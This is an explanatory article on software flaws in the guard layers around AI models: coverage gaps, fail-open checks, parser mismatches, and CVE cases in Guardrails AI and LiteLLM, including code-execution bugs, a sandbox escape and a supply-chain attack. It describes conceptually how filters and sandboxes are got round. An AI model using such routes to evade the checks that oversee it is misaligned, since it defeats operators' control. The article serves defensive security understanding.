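# Software vulnerabilities in AI guardrails and moderation systems

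## How checks are built around a model

Companies that offer an AI model to the public usually put other software between people and the model, such as filters that search for forbidden words, classifiers that score a text for violence or self-harm, servers that hold access keys, and code that determines whether a model's proposed command may run. Vendors usually call this software "guardrails", or "moderation" where the main concern is what people write and read. A broader term, *guard layer*, covers all the software around a model that inspects, blocks or alters its inputs, outputs or actions. A *check* is one component that returns a verdict, such as allow or block. For example, an online shop's chat assistant might have a check that looks for phone numbers in customers' messages. Its guard layer would be that check plus the software that supplies its input and the software that acts on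 its verdict.

The guard layer is ordinary software, so it can crash, time out, misread its input, skip a field or run an attacker's code. These failures can happen without anyone manipulating the model. The easiest way to find the weak points is to follow one request from start to finish.

### The path of a request

Suppose a customer of an online garden shop types "Can I return a cracked flowerpot?"

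The shop's application puts the question into a list of messages. Each message has a role: system for the shop's own instructions, user for the customer, and assistant for the model's earlier answers. The application usually sends the whole list again at every turn. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library tells developers to add a customer's message to the list only after it has passed the checks. If the application adds the message before checking it, the message stays in the list even if a check blocks it, and goes to the model with every later question.

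The list then reaches a *gateway*, a server between applications and model providers that routes requests, holds access keys and often runs the checks. The shop's gateway might send English questions to one provider and French ones to another. *PLLuM* (2025), which presents a family of Polish language models, describes a guard layer in this position. Every request to the model and every response from it passes through this layer. The layer accepts the same request format as OpenAI's service, so existing applications can use it without new code.

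The gateway first parses the request, turning a string of characters into fields with names and values. The model provider's software later parses the request again. The design is safe only if both programs get the same result. A mismatch is called a *parser differential*, as when one calendar program reads 03/04 as 3 April and another reads it as 4 March. The check then approves a different text from the one the model receives.

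The guard layer has to pick out the parts to inspect. *Concepts*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes an interface in which a message holds up to ten blocks of content and the checks accept only text blocks. A check runs only if the request contains a field for it. If the field is missing, the response leaves out that check's result without reporting an error. Microsoft applies its standard harm categories to the latest user message. Developers who want a document inside a prompt inspected for hidden instructions must mark it with tags and "escape" its text, which means writing special characters as codes so that they don't cause parsing errors.

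Microsoft's own illustration of escaping contains a slip. An email greets "Josè", with a grave accent, and the escaped version has the code for "é", with an acute one. A person reads straight past this. A program that compares the two character by character finds two different names. Programmers deal with the milder form of the problem by *normalization*, converting equivalent forms of a text or file path to one standard form before comparing them. It makes a single character "é" match a plain "e" followed by a separate accent mark, for instance. (It would not rescue Josè, since those really are different letters.)

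Later checks cannot assess content that the extraction step leaves out. A *coverage gap* is a route, field or kind of content that the operator believes a check covers but it doesn't. For example, the garden shop might inspect chat messages but forget the captions on customers' photos. Gaps become more likely as the number of routes grows. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists five places for checks in its NeMo Guardrails library: on the user's input, on documents the system retrieves, on the course of the conversation, on calls to outside tools, and on the output. Microsoft gives an example of a gap in its Foundry platform. An operator sets a violence check on a model. Someone then builds an agent on that model, with a violence check for user input and final output but none for tools. The agent's settings fully replace the model's, so no check scans what the agent sends to a tool or what comes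 back. Microsoft documents this behavior, but an operator who hasn't read the page could easily assume that the model's settings still apply.

Checks that need little computation usually run first. WSO2, a maker of gateway software, offers checks that match a pattern, count words or sentences, or validate web addresses, and runs them in a set order. Many such filters are lists. A *denylist* forbids the items on it and permits everything else, and an *allowlist* does the opposite. The garden shop could put rival shops' names on a denylist and its own website on an allowlist, as the only address the assistant may link to. A pattern filter works if the text arrives in the form the filter's author expected and matching finishes quickly, but neither is certain.

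*Guard models* come after the patterns. They are machine-learning models, often language models, that serve as checks. A small one might sort the shop's questions into "about gardening" and "not about gardening". Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, with four levels of severity from safe to high. A guard model can run on a different machine from the application or belong to a different company. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, a check may call a third party's service, a specially trained model, or the same model that the application uses for its answers. Conventional code around each of these sends the text, waits, reads the reply and compares it with a threshold.

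That code can also go wrong. The AWS interface with the typed blocks returns scores but does not stop any content, so an application that records the score and carries on has no protection. Thresholds are also easy to set incorrectly. Microsoft's Foundry page reverses the labels, calling the setting that flags low severity and above "least restrictive" and the one that flags only the worst content "most restrictive". Because of such mistakes, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) counts rule sets and filter lists as safety-critical configuration. In OpenAI's library, checks at the "input" stage run at the same time as the call to the model, which shortens the customer's wait but means that the model may already be working when the check returns its result.

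A guard model sometimes gives no verdict, because it is down or slow, or because the code that reads its reply cannot interpret it. A check that then lets the request through *fails open*, and one that refuses it *fails closed*. MITRE, the American nonprofit that maintains the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, explains in *CWE-636* that designers choose to fail open to keep a product running and its support costs low. MITRE objects that this gives administrators a false sense of security. Its entry cites a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, so the dispute is much older than language models. Some AI vendors fail open by default.

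If the question passes the checks, the model writes a text answer or proposes an action, such as looking up the flowerpot's order number. For actions, the guard layer often adds a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits what the code inside it can reach. The shop's sandbox could let the assistant's code calculate postage but block it from the customer files. This protection depends on the check and the sandbox interpreting commands and file names the same way the operating system does.

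The answer then goes through its own checks. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the service returns the answer unchanged, masks sensitive details in it, or replaces it with a prepared message. The application has to detect which of these happened. Microsoft's service returns an error code for a forbidden prompt, but when it filters the model's reply, it returns the usual success code and records the filtering in a separate field. A developer who checks only the status code will mistake an empty or cut-off answer for a complete one.

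Checking the answer is harder when it is streamed, meaning that the customer sees it appear bit by bit. PLLuM's guard layer holds back each sentence until it is complete, checks it, and then releases it. This works as long as each sentence can be judged alone. Redpanda, a data-streaming company whose platform checks output in batches, warns that when the check blocks a batch, the customer has already received the earlier ones.

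### Wrong verdicts and faulty code

If the gardening classifier labels "How do I get rid of a mole?" as a medical question, its code has run as intended but its verdict is wrong. This is an accuracy problem, which developers can address with better training data or a different threshold. If the classifier never receives the question because the extraction code skipped the field it was in, more training won't help, and someone has to repair the code.

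Some policies cannot be enforced perfectly, however well a guard is engineered. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any finite string, a guard that a computer can run can block every forbidden output and pass every permissible one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output violates the policy. One direction follows almost immediately, since a perfect guard would itself be such an algorithm. Where no such algorithm exists, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permissible outputs. If it wrongly blocked only finitely many, adding a list of those exceptions would produce the impossible algorithm. The theorem gives no error rate for any real filter, and it does not excuse a filter that fails to check a field.

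The organizations that number and track software flaws make much the same distinction. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the public register of vulnerabilities, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not count as a vulnerability unless, for example, the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. In the 2024 version, the example of an exception was a product that explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to. The test now depends less on what the vendor promises and more on how the product is built, which suits guard layers better because their makers rarely promise to catch any particular sentence.

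NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues for a similar division from the model's side. It holds that a model that yields to a cleverly worded prompt is computing as its training shaped it, and that any vulnerability lies in the application that failed to detect or limit such prompts. If this view is combined with the CVE rule, a jailbreak that gets past a working filter receives no entry for either the model or the filter, because the model isn't at fault and the filter was only imperfect. That seems right for a register meant to tell people what to patch, but it makes the register a poor guide to how often harmful content gets through.

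When the check is itself a language model, it can be hard to tell a bad judgment from a software flaw. Such a guard model receives the customer's text in the same prompt as its own instructions. If it follows a sentence in that text as an instruction, the failure could be either a bad judgment or a flaw in the code that assembled the prompt. MITRE's catalogue allows for the second reading because it includes a weakness type for failing to separate input from instructions in a prompt. OpenAI (2025) does not assign CVE numbers to jailbreaks or policy bypasses. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* acknowledges that it is still hard to distinguish attacks on AI from the underlying weaknesses. It also says that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities come down to weaknesses found in most kinds of software.

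A rough way to classify a fault is by what would fix it. It is an accuracy problem if only retraining or a new threshold would work, and a software flaw if a programmer could fix it by changing a line of code, a default or a time limit. The test is inconclusive for the guard model that obeyed the customer, because both kinds of repair might help. It works better for a guard model that reaches the right verdict but writes such a long reply that the time limit expires. That is a software flaw, because the surrounding code discards a correct verdict.

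### What a faulty check can do

A guardrail can fail by letting harmful content through or by blocking legitimate use. The mild form of the second failure is a false alarm, which is common enough that Microsoft's troubleshooting page has an entry for it. The severe form is *denial of service*, making a service unusable by exhausting it or by causing it to refuse legitimate requests, as when a caller keeps the garden shop's only phone line busy all afternoon. The CVE rules generally exclude attacks that rely on volume alone, but a product that lacks the common defenses against them may qualify. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* points out that a guard could prevent every unsafe output and still create risk through what it withholds.

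A check can also introduce a new risk by giving attackers a way into the server. Checks must take in text from strangers. Some load rules, packages or small programs that other people wrote, and many run on the gateway, where the keys for every model the company pays for are kept. A flaw in a check can therefore harm the operator much more than one bad answer would, and each added check gives attackers more code to reach.

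### How to read a vulnerability entry

Public knowledge of such flaws comes mostly from advisories, which follow a standard format. A *CVE* number identifies one vulnerability. A *CWE* number identifies a type of weakness in MITRE's catalogue. A *CVSS* score rates severity from 0 to 10. The CVE Program's 2024 rules require a record to include at least one affected product, the type of vulnerability, a description and a public reference. They also recommend listing the fixed versions.

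CVE-2026-73421, from July 2026, is a good example to practice on. It affects Auth.js, a library websites use to sign people in, and appears in GCVE's *CWE-636* listing, a public database page with 129 fail-open flaws. The affected versions run from 5.0.0-beta.0 up to but not including 5.0.0-beta.32. The advisory's text still has an unfilled placeholder instead of the fixed version number, so the structured fields are worth checking too.

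The vulnerability affects a site only if two conditions hold. The site's configuration must be broken, for example because someone removed a setting during an update, and the site must check only whether a sign-in record exists, without looking inside it. Under those conditions, the library supplied an error message in place of the record. The check passed because the error message existed, so the site treated every visitor as signed in.

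The entry lists two weakness types, improper authorization (CWE-285) and failing open (CWE-636). It rates the severity as critical (9.0 or higher) because an attacker can exploit the flaw over the network without an account or help from any user. A successful attack seriously compromises confidentiality and integrity but does not affect availability. The rating also records that the attack requires a precondition, which here is the broken configuration described earlier.

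A high score doesn't show that an attack has occurred. At a CVE Program (2026) forum in July, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable said that a CVE record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but not whether an organization should fix it first. To decide that, the organization needs to know whether anyone is exploiting the vulnerability and whether its own systems are exposed. Under the CVE rules, the organizations that assign CVE numbers should treat insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, but they can make an exception for defaults that are consistently documented and widely known. A check designed to fail open may therefore never get a CVE record if that behavior is publicly documented.

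A service with no CVE numbers may still have had flaws. OpenAI generally assigns CVE numbers to flaws in software it distributes, but generally not to flaws on its own servers, where customers have nothing to install. As a result, guard layers that run only in a vendor's cloud can fail and be fixed without leaving a public record, and the published cases lean toward software that customers run themselves.

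## Guardrails AI: code run from policy files and packages

Guardrails AI is an open-source Python library, maintained by a company of the same name, that developers use to add checks to applications built on language models. The garden shop could use the library to require a fixed format for every answer, or to block any answer that gives medical advice. The library often runs where it can access API keys, cloud credentials and other secrets, according to *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package*, an analysis by the security company Gurucul.

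Each check in the library is a *validator*, a small program that passes or fails a piece of text. Guardrails AI distributes validators separately, so developers install only the ones they need, and runs a catalogue of them called the Hub. Until version 0.6, a failed validation had no effect unless the developer specified one. A failure now raises an error by default.

Developers can also keep their rules in a file. *Guardrails RAIL XXE* (2024), an advisory from JFrog, another security company, describes RAIL as a format that Guardrails AI invented to enforce formatting checks on a model's output. RAIL is based on XML, which labels parts of a text with named tags. A RAIL file for the garden shop might contain the prompt, the kind of answer expected, and a list of validators with their settings, such as a maximum length of 200 characters.

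### A policy file that could fetch other files

An XML document can define an abbreviation, called an *external entity*, whose full text is in another file or at a web address. A parser that supports this feature fetches the text and inserts it wherever the abbreviation appears. A publisher could use it to keep one copyright notice for a hundred manuals. But the document's author can also name any file that the parsing program is allowed to read.

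Guardrails AI's parser followed such references. Natan Nehorai of JFrog found the flaw, now tracked as CVE-2024-6961, and JFrog published it on July 21, 2024. In JFrog's demonstration, the contents of a private file on the application's machine were inserted into the prompt and sent to the model's provider. The model repeated them in its answer, which the library returned as validated output because the policy required only text.

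The library's developers had assumed that whoever wrote a RAIL file was entitled to read the files on the machine that loaded it. An attack could do harm only if an application loaded an outsider's RAIL file and the outsider had some way to see the result. GitLab's *CVE-2024-6961* (2024) gives a severity of 5.9, with a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity or availability. The rating is for an attack that is difficult but needs no help from a user. That fits a service that loads strangers' RAIL files automatically better than it fits a developer who downloads one. The flaw affects all versions before 0.5.0, and upgrading to 0.5.0 or later fixes it. JFrog offers no workaround for people who can't upgrade.

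### Settings evaluated as Python

When JFrog published its finding, HiddenLayer, another security company, had already been trying for two weeks to report a worse flaw in the same file format. Leo Ring, an intern there, had found that the library passed some of the text in a RAIL file to Python's `eval` function, which runs text as program code. HiddenLayer's *Eval on XML parameters allows arbitrary code execution when loading RAIL file* (2024) describes the flaw, CVE-2024-45858.

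The vulnerability came from how the library converted validator settings, such as a number or a list of permitted words, from the text stored in an XML file. If the file's author had marked a setting in a certain way, the library evaluated it as a Python expression using `eval`, so "3 + 4" would become 7. A comment in the source code describes these settings as Python expressions, so the evaluation was deliberate. However, `eval` also accepts expressions that delete files or start other programs. The surrounding code caught some errors, mostly from expressions that Python couldn't make sense of, but a harmful expression that worked as its author intended would raise no error.

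The victim only had to load the file. HiddenLayer suggests the victim might have found it recommended on a forum or in a GitHub repository. The hidden code would run as the library read the policy, before any validator had checked any output, and it could do whatever the victim's own programs could do.

HiddenLayer rates the severity at 7.8, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1432* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, lists it as 8.8. The ratings differ in one field: HiddenLayer counts the attack as local, because the code runs when someone opens a file on their own machine, and OSV counts it as a network attack. Both choices are defensible for a file that a person downloads and then opens.

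The disagreement about versions matters more in practice. HiddenLayer's advisory lists 0.2.9 to 0.5.0 as affected, but its timeline says the maintainers put the fix into version 0.5.10, on September 17, 2024. The timeline is right. The official CVE record, which HiddenLayer also wrote and GCVE (2024) reproduces, gives the range as 0.2.9 up to but not including 0.5.10. OSV lists every affected release, ending with 0.5.9. The confusion may have arisen because the risky code was in more than one place. Safety's *CVE-2024-45858* (2024), from a company that scans Python packages, locates it in a different source file from the one HiddenLayer analyzed.

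A team running 0.5.5 that trusted the advisory's first lines would have left the flaw in place, as would a team that had moved to 0.5.0 in July to stop the file leak. The CVE record also contains the opposite mistake, because CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added an entry that lists the repaired version 0.5.10 as vulnerable.

The fix came ten weeks after HiddenLayer's first message on July 8. The company's timeline lists nothing between July 16, when the maintainers asked for the report by email, and September 6, when HiddenLayer made a last attempt before going public. The fix followed eleven days after that attempt. At the time of disclosure, CISA noted that a demonstration of the attack existed but did not report that anyone had used it. In October 2026, an automated forecast attached to the record put the chance of exploitation within a month at about 0.4%.

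### A script chosen by the package

Developers also took rules from strangers through the Hub, and replacing the evaluated settings did not make that safer. When someone installed a validator with the library's Hub command, the library first downloaded the package's *manifest*, a file that describes the package and how to install it. One field in the manifest could name a script to run after installation. The library used that field to locate the script, then ran the script without validating the field's contents.

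This flaw, CVE-2026-31233, could cause harm only if an attacker could publish a package on the Hub and a victim installed it. The library's developers had assumed that anything from the Hub was safe to run. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31233* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.8, which seems too high because that score is for an attack that needs no user action, and the same page says the victim must install the package. Counting the installation as user action would lower the score to 8.8. NVD's *CVE-2026-31233 Detail* (2026), the US government's record of the flaw, has no severity assessment of its own.

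A validator is itself a program, so a malicious one could do damage without the script as soon as an application used it. The script allows the damage to happen earlier, during installation. A developer who downloads a validator to read its code before using it would already be too late. Installation may also happen on a different machine from the one that runs the finished application, such as a build server that holds the keys for publishing software.

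It is unclear whether anyone has fixed this flaw. The records list 0.6.7 as the last affected version, but the library had reached 0.10.0 when the flaw became public on May 12, 2026. In June, GitLab's page still stated that no solution was available, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-347* (2026) listed no fixed version at the start of July. Version 0.6.7 may be the last version with the flaw, or only the last one its finder examined. Either way, a scanner that compares version numbers would not flag 0.10.0. Guardrails AI now tells users in its documentation to install validators as ordinary Python packages, which avoids the Hub's installer, but neither database lists this as a fix.

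### The malicious release of May 2026

Developers publish ordinary Python packages on PyPI, the Python Package Index, for others to install. At about 6 p.m. Pacific time on May 11, 2026, an attacker published a version of Guardrails AI there, 0.10.1, that the maintainers had not made.

*Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026), by SafeDep, a company that scans packages for malware, compared version 0.10.1 with the genuine 0.10.0. The attacker had added 15 lines to one file and changed nothing else. On Linux machines, these lines downloaded a second program from the attacker's server and ran it. They ran when an application loaded the library, not when someone installed it, so a scanner that only installed the package in a sandbox would have detected nothing unusual. The attacker had not disguised the lines, but they were only in the PyPI package, so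 a developer who reviewed the public source code on GitHub would not have found them.

SafeDep could not retrieve the second program before access to the attacker's server was cut off. OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), based on a report from Google's open-source security team, describes software that steals credentials, tries to remain on the machine, and uses the stolen credentials to spread into every other package it can reach. It attributes the attack to a criminal group called TeamPCP. Guardrails AI was a small part of that evening's attack, in which SafeDep counted 404 malicious versions of more than 170 packages, nearly all on npm, the JavaScript equivalent of PyPI. Cluley's *Shai-Hulud hackers* (2026) reports that Australian police charged two men in August over their alleged involvement in the group.

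This kind of attack is called a *supply-chain compromise*, because the attacker reaches victims through a supplier they already trust. SafeDep didn't know how the attacker had obtained the right to publish, but the maintainers later explained it in an advisory that Gurucul summarizes. The attacker used a GitHub access token stolen from an employee, which works like a password for programs, to start automated jobs in several of the company's repositories. Those jobs had access to the secrets for publishing releases, which the attacker used to upload 0.10.1.

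Attackers had tried much the same thing the year before. PyPI's *Token Exfiltration Campaign via GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) describes how they altered automated jobs in many projects to send publishing tokens to outside servers. They stole some tokens but do not appear to have used them on PyPI.

Security researchers identified the malicious version within about two hours, according to the maintainers' account in OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026). PyPI then quarantined the project, which stopped all installations. This timing is consistent with that of SafeDep, which independently found the project already in quarantine at about 03:05 UTC on May 12 (8:05 p.m. Pacific time on May 11). The maintainers say the release affected people who installed 0.10.1 on May 11, but that is the date in California. In UTC, which most servers use for their logs, the release appeared at about 1 a.m. on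 May 12, so an administrator who searched those logs only for May 11 would have missed it.

A malicious release can reach many machines in two hours if they fetch the newest version automatically. When attackers tampered with LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that also had a flaw in how it ran submitted guardrail code, the malicious release was available for about two and a half hours. PyPI (2026) estimated that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations took the latest version instead of a specified one. Developers who "pin" a dependency, or name the exact version they want, would not have received Guardrails AI 0.10.1 unless they asked for it. SafeDep also recommends a cooldown, a rule against installing anything released in the last few days. A cooldown would have kept out 0.10.1, but it would also delay repairs such as 0.5.10.

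The maintainers reported that they had seen no requests to their servers from the malicious version and had found no evidence in their system and access logs that anyone had taken user data through their systems. But the added code contacted the attacker's server, so data could have been stolen from a user's machine without leaving any trace in Guardrails AI's logs. CISA's June note on the official record lists no known exploitation.

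The flaw, CVE-2026-45758, has a severity score of 9.6 and affects only version 0.10.1. The maintainers first told users to go back to 0.10.0 and install it directly from GitHub, because the quarantine also blocked clean versions. MITRE's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026), the official record published on June 5, also lists 0.10.2 as safe. Changing versions does not protect credentials that have already been stolen, so the maintainers also advised anyone who had installed 0.10.1 to replace every credential the machine could reach and check their GitHub accounts for unauthorized changes. On May 13 the company planned to cancel all API keys for the Hub and Snowglobe, another of its services.

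### Whether the authors of rules are trusted

The two RAIL flaws matter little if an organization writes all its own policy files. Suppose the garden shop's programmers keep these files next to the application's code and review both. A programmer who wanted to run something harmful on the server could already put it in the application, so a setting that runs as Python lets them do nothing new. In this case, the objection that policy files come from trusted developers is correct, and a severity of 7.8 overstates the danger.

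The objection fails when whoever writes the rules has fewer permissions than the program that reads them. The shop might let its customer service manager edit the policy file but not the application. With the old parser, a manager who could change the maximum length of an answer could also run code on the server. So could a stranger whose file a developer downloaded, which is the case JFrog and HiddenLayer had in mind. Many people who would hesitate to run a stranger's program will open a stranger's settings file because it doesn't look like a program. Sharing is also the purpose of the Hub. Users of version 0.10.1 were right to trust the maintainers, but the attacker was publishing with the maintainers' credentials.

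Even if the parser is perfect, anyone who can edit the shop's policy can delete the rule against medical advice. The harm from that is limited to what the model might then write, whereas code that runs on the server can read the shop's keys and copy its customer files. A careful parser keeps a bad rule from running such code.

Policy files should be treated as hostile, just as programmers generally learn to treat user input. The guard layer checks a customer's message before it reaches the model, but it has to load its rules before it can check anything, so nothing checks the policy file first. The parser therefore has to be safe on its own. For RAIL files, that means refusing external references and accepting only plain values, such as numbers, text and lists, as settings. This is slightly less convenient for policy writers, who have to move any calculations out of the settings and into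 the application's code, where reviewers will expect them and read them as code.

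## LiteLLM: running submitted guardrail code on the gateway

LiteLLM, the open-source gateway, lets an administrator submit a check written in Python, which the gateway then runs. In Guardrails AI, the dangerous code was instead hidden in files and packages.

Running untrusted code on a LiteLLM gateway is risky because the gateway stores a company's access keys, spending limits and logs. It gives applications one interface to more than 100 model providers. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM*, a security company's analysis from June 2026, notes that the gateway encrypts the provider keys in its database but keeps the decryption key on the same server. Someone who could run code on the garden shop's gateway could spend the shop's money with every provider, read customers' questions and change the answers. LiteLLM has also had a check that missed a field of the request, but a flaw in how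 the gateway runs checks can give an attacker this access even if every check returns the right verdict.

Custom Python checks are useful because ready-made filters don't fit every business. A filter for phone numbers might also catch the garden shop's order numbers, and a few lines of code could tell them apart. LiteLLM's *Custom Code Guardrail* describes a check as a function that receives text, images or tool calls and then allows, blocks, flags or changes them. Its examples include routine tasks such as blocking US Social Security numbers or masking email addresses. One example calls an outside moderation service and allows the text if the call fails, so a developer who copies it unchanged gets a check that fails open. For administrators who want short delays and no extra cost, LiteLLM's *v1.81.14* release notes recommend built-in checks that run directly on the gateway.

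Even a short check can contain a mistake, and a mistake that blocks every message would shut down the shop's assistant, so administrators want to try checks out first. LiteLLM's *Guardrail Testing Playground* describes a page for comparing how several checks respond to the same sample text. The first flaw was in another function, which runs a new Python check on sample text before anyone puts it into use.

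### A word filter as a sandbox

LiteLLM's developers knew that submitted code could be dangerous, so they wrote their own sandbox for it. On February 13, 2026, the German security company X41 D-Sec found a way for code to escape the sandbox. The company's *Guardrail Sandbox Escape in LiteLLM* (2026) describes the flaw, which was later assigned CVE-2026-40217.

The submitted code ran inside the gateway's process, which also held the keys. The sandbox relied on a filter that rejected any program whose source text contained a forbidden word. The default container, which packaged the gateway with its dependencies, ran the gateway as root, the account with the most permissions, so code that escaped the sandbox had those permissions too.

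Obsidian found another cause in how the gateway started the code. The developers supplied an allowlist of safe helper functions and meant the code to have access to nothing else. But Python automatically adds its standard built-in functions, including those that open files and load other software, unless the calling program withholds them, which the gateway did not do.

The word filter could not make up for this because it checked only the program's text. A program can assemble a forbidden word from pieces while it runs, after the filter has finished. It can also reach a forbidden function without naming it, by following a chain of references from a harmless Python object to a powerful one.

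Blocking more words doesn't solve the problem. A general-purpose language has endless ways to write the same operation, and a very strict filter would reject legitimate checks that happened to use the blocked words. Keyword filters on chat messages have a similar weakness, but rewording a message may lose some of its meaning, while a reworded program can do exactly the same thing as the original.

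On February 18, after X41 D-Sec had reported the vulnerability, LiteLLM's developers expected to have a fix by the end of the following week. In March, an email to their technical contact bounced. On April 6, two days before the agreed embargo ended, they asked X41 D-Sec to resubmit the report through GitHub. There was still no patch when X41 D-Sec published its findings on April 8.

The advisory suggested temporary measures such as blocking outside access to the test function, restricting the master key to trusted administrators, and not running the gateway as root. The copy sent to a security mailing list had a heading for these measures but no text under it. Solar Designer (2026) posted the missing text on April 10 in *Re*, a reply to the list.

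### RestrictedPython, and the version that has it

The fix replaced the homemade sandbox with RestrictedPython, an open-source package. RestrictedPython parses the submitted program and compiles only a permitted part of the language. It also rewrites certain operations, such as reading an object's attributes, so that they go through functions that can block them while the program runs. These functions can therefore block a forbidden name even if the program assembles it at runtime.

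According to LiteLLM's current documentation, submitted code cannot import other software, open files or evaluate text as code. It can make web requests only to public addresses and to hosts an administrator has listed. The gateway refuses the request if a check runs longer than the default limit of 30 seconds. The garden shop's check for phone numbers would work within all these limits.

The code still runs in the gateway's process, so a flaw in the new sandbox could expose the same keys. Running the gateway under an ordinary account instead of root would protect other parts of the container but not the keys, because the gateway must be able to read them. It would be safer to run each check in a separate process that never receives the keys.

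LiteLLM fixed the vulnerability in version 1.83.10, although published sources disagree about the number. LiteLLM's release notes, *v1.83.10*, list the switch to RestrictedPython among that version's changes. The version data in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2601* (2026) also lists 1.83.10 as fixed and 1.83.9 as the last affected release, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-40217* (2026) matches that data. However, the project's advisory text, reproduced on the same OSV page, gives 1.83.11 as the earliest version to install. This mistake is less harmful than the one in HiddenLayer's advisory on Guardrails AI, because a team that follows the LiteLLM advisory only installs a later version than it needs.

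### What the honeypots recorded

A *honeypot* is a decoy that imitates a real service and records what strangers send to it. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* reports 569 requests to the test function on the security company's honeypots between April 15 and May 24, 2026. On the first day, the honeypots received 520 identical, harmless probes that only tested whether the function would run submitted code. Over the full period, the senders tried 47 different keys, all guesses at default or example values, and sent 64 requests with no key.

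The developers merged the new code on April 15, which Zenity Labs gives as the fix date, but the stable release came out on April 22, according to Obsidian's timeline. During that week, people were looking for vulnerable gateways while most operators had no stable version with the fix to install.

The later requests included attempts to read secrets and run commands. Zenity Labs repeated captured attacks against a vulnerable gateway in its laboratory. The word filter stopped the crudest kind, which made no effort to avoid it, but two kinds that were more careful got through.

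Hardly anyone has an honest reason to send a Python check to a stranger's decoy, so the requests are good evidence that people were looking for this flaw within a week of its publication and hoped to find default keys. They are not evidence of successful break-ins, because a decoy cannot show whether the same people reached a real gateway, whether that gateway had an affected version, or whether a guessed key worked there. The total does not indicate how many attackers there were either. Zenity Labs traced the probes to two internet addresses, and one automated scanner can send hundreds of requests in minutes. Some scanners belong to researchers counting vulnerable machines.

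On June 15, three weeks after the last request in Zenity Labs' data, CISA's entry on this flaw in MITRE's *CVE-2026-40217* (2026) noted a working demonstration but no active exploitation. The same month, The Hacker News (2026) reported that CISA had added a related LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42271, to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. That flaw was also in a preview function, which let users try out a connection to an outside tool before saving it and accepted a command to run on the gateway's machine. Any user with a valid key could exploit it. By September, Wiz, a cloud security company, had also recorded attacks on LiteLLM with its own honeypots, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026).

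LiteLLM has since announced that it will send customers fixes for its most severe flaws privately before publishing them. It argues that this gives organizations time to upgrade before attackers can use AI agents to work out an attack from the patch. The policy would have done little here, since X41 D-Sec's advisory had been public for a week before the first recorded probe, and a faster response to the February report would have helped more.

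### The path without the filter

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3478* (2026) describes a second flaw, CVE-2026-59821, in the functions for creating and changing live checks. These functions lacked the test function's protections, so an administrator could bypass the word filter by saving a Python check directly without testing it. This omission is odd because a saved check can run on every customer's message, while a test runs once. MITRE's record classifies the flaw in the test function as an "unprotected alternate channel", but that label would suit CVE-2026-59821 better.

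Version 1.82.0 gave the live functions the same protections as the test function. X41 D-Sec had already found a way around those protections, so both remained vulnerable until version 1.83.10 adopted RestrictedPython. The project's advisory on the first flaw had suggested blocking the test function as a workaround. That workaround therefore left another route open to anyone with an administrator key.

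The official record of CVE-2026-59821 appeared on July 8, 2026, after both fixes were available. Obsidian had reported what appears to be the same flaw in February and counted it as part of CVE-2026-40217, so older accounts may use that number for both flaws.

LiteLLM's developers rated the severity of the second flaw 2.1 out of 10, while the business software company Red Hat rated it 7.2. Both said an attacker needs high privileges. The project's entry in MITRE's *LiteLLM* (2026) rates the effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability as low, while Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59821* rates all three as high because a successful attacker can run any Python code in the gateway's process and read its secrets.

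The two scores also use different versions of the CVSS scale. GitLab's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026) uses the same version as Red Hat but the project's low estimates of harm, and gives a score of 4.7. The disagreement about harm therefore accounts for 2.5 of the 5.1 points between Red Hat's score and the project's. The other 2.6 come from the change of scale, including the newer version's field for preconditions, which the project filled in.

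| Who scored CVE-2026-59821 | CVSS version | Estimated harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM's developers | 4.0 | Low | 2.1 |
| GitLab | 3.1 | Low | 4.7 |
| Red Hat | 3.1 | High | 7.2 |

Red Hat's estimate of the harm is more convincing. According to the project's own advisory, the flaw could allow arbitrary code execution and expose secrets, and neither is a low impact on a server that holds many access keys. The project's advisory on the first flaw, which lets code escape into the same process, also lists high estimates of harm and a score of 7.5 on the newer scale.

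The first flaw's score of 8.8 on the older scale is probably too high, though. The score in both Red Hat's *CVE-2026-40217* and MITRE's record is based on an attacker needing only low privileges, but according to the project's advisory, an attacker needs an administrator's credential in default configurations. Correcting the privileges field lowers the score to 7.2, the same as Red Hat's rating for the second flaw.

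### How hard it was to get an administrator key

A reasonable argument for low scores is that escaping from the sandbox gives an administrator no access they don't already have. LiteLLM administrators can connect the gateway to outside tools, some of which it starts as programs on its own machine. Obsidian found that in version 1.88.0, released after all these repairs, an administrator could still use this feature to run commands as root. It regards this as a trade-off rather than a bug, and advises companies to treat administrator access as access to the whole server.

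The argument holds only if administrator keys are hard for anyone else to get, but on many gateways they were easy to get. Some gateways had no master key, so LiteLLM could treat every caller as an administrator. Others had a key that anyone could look up. A LiteLLM guardrail tutorial includes a short example key in a sample request, and Zenity Labs found the same key in the project's example settings file, where an operator in a hurry might well leave it unchanged.

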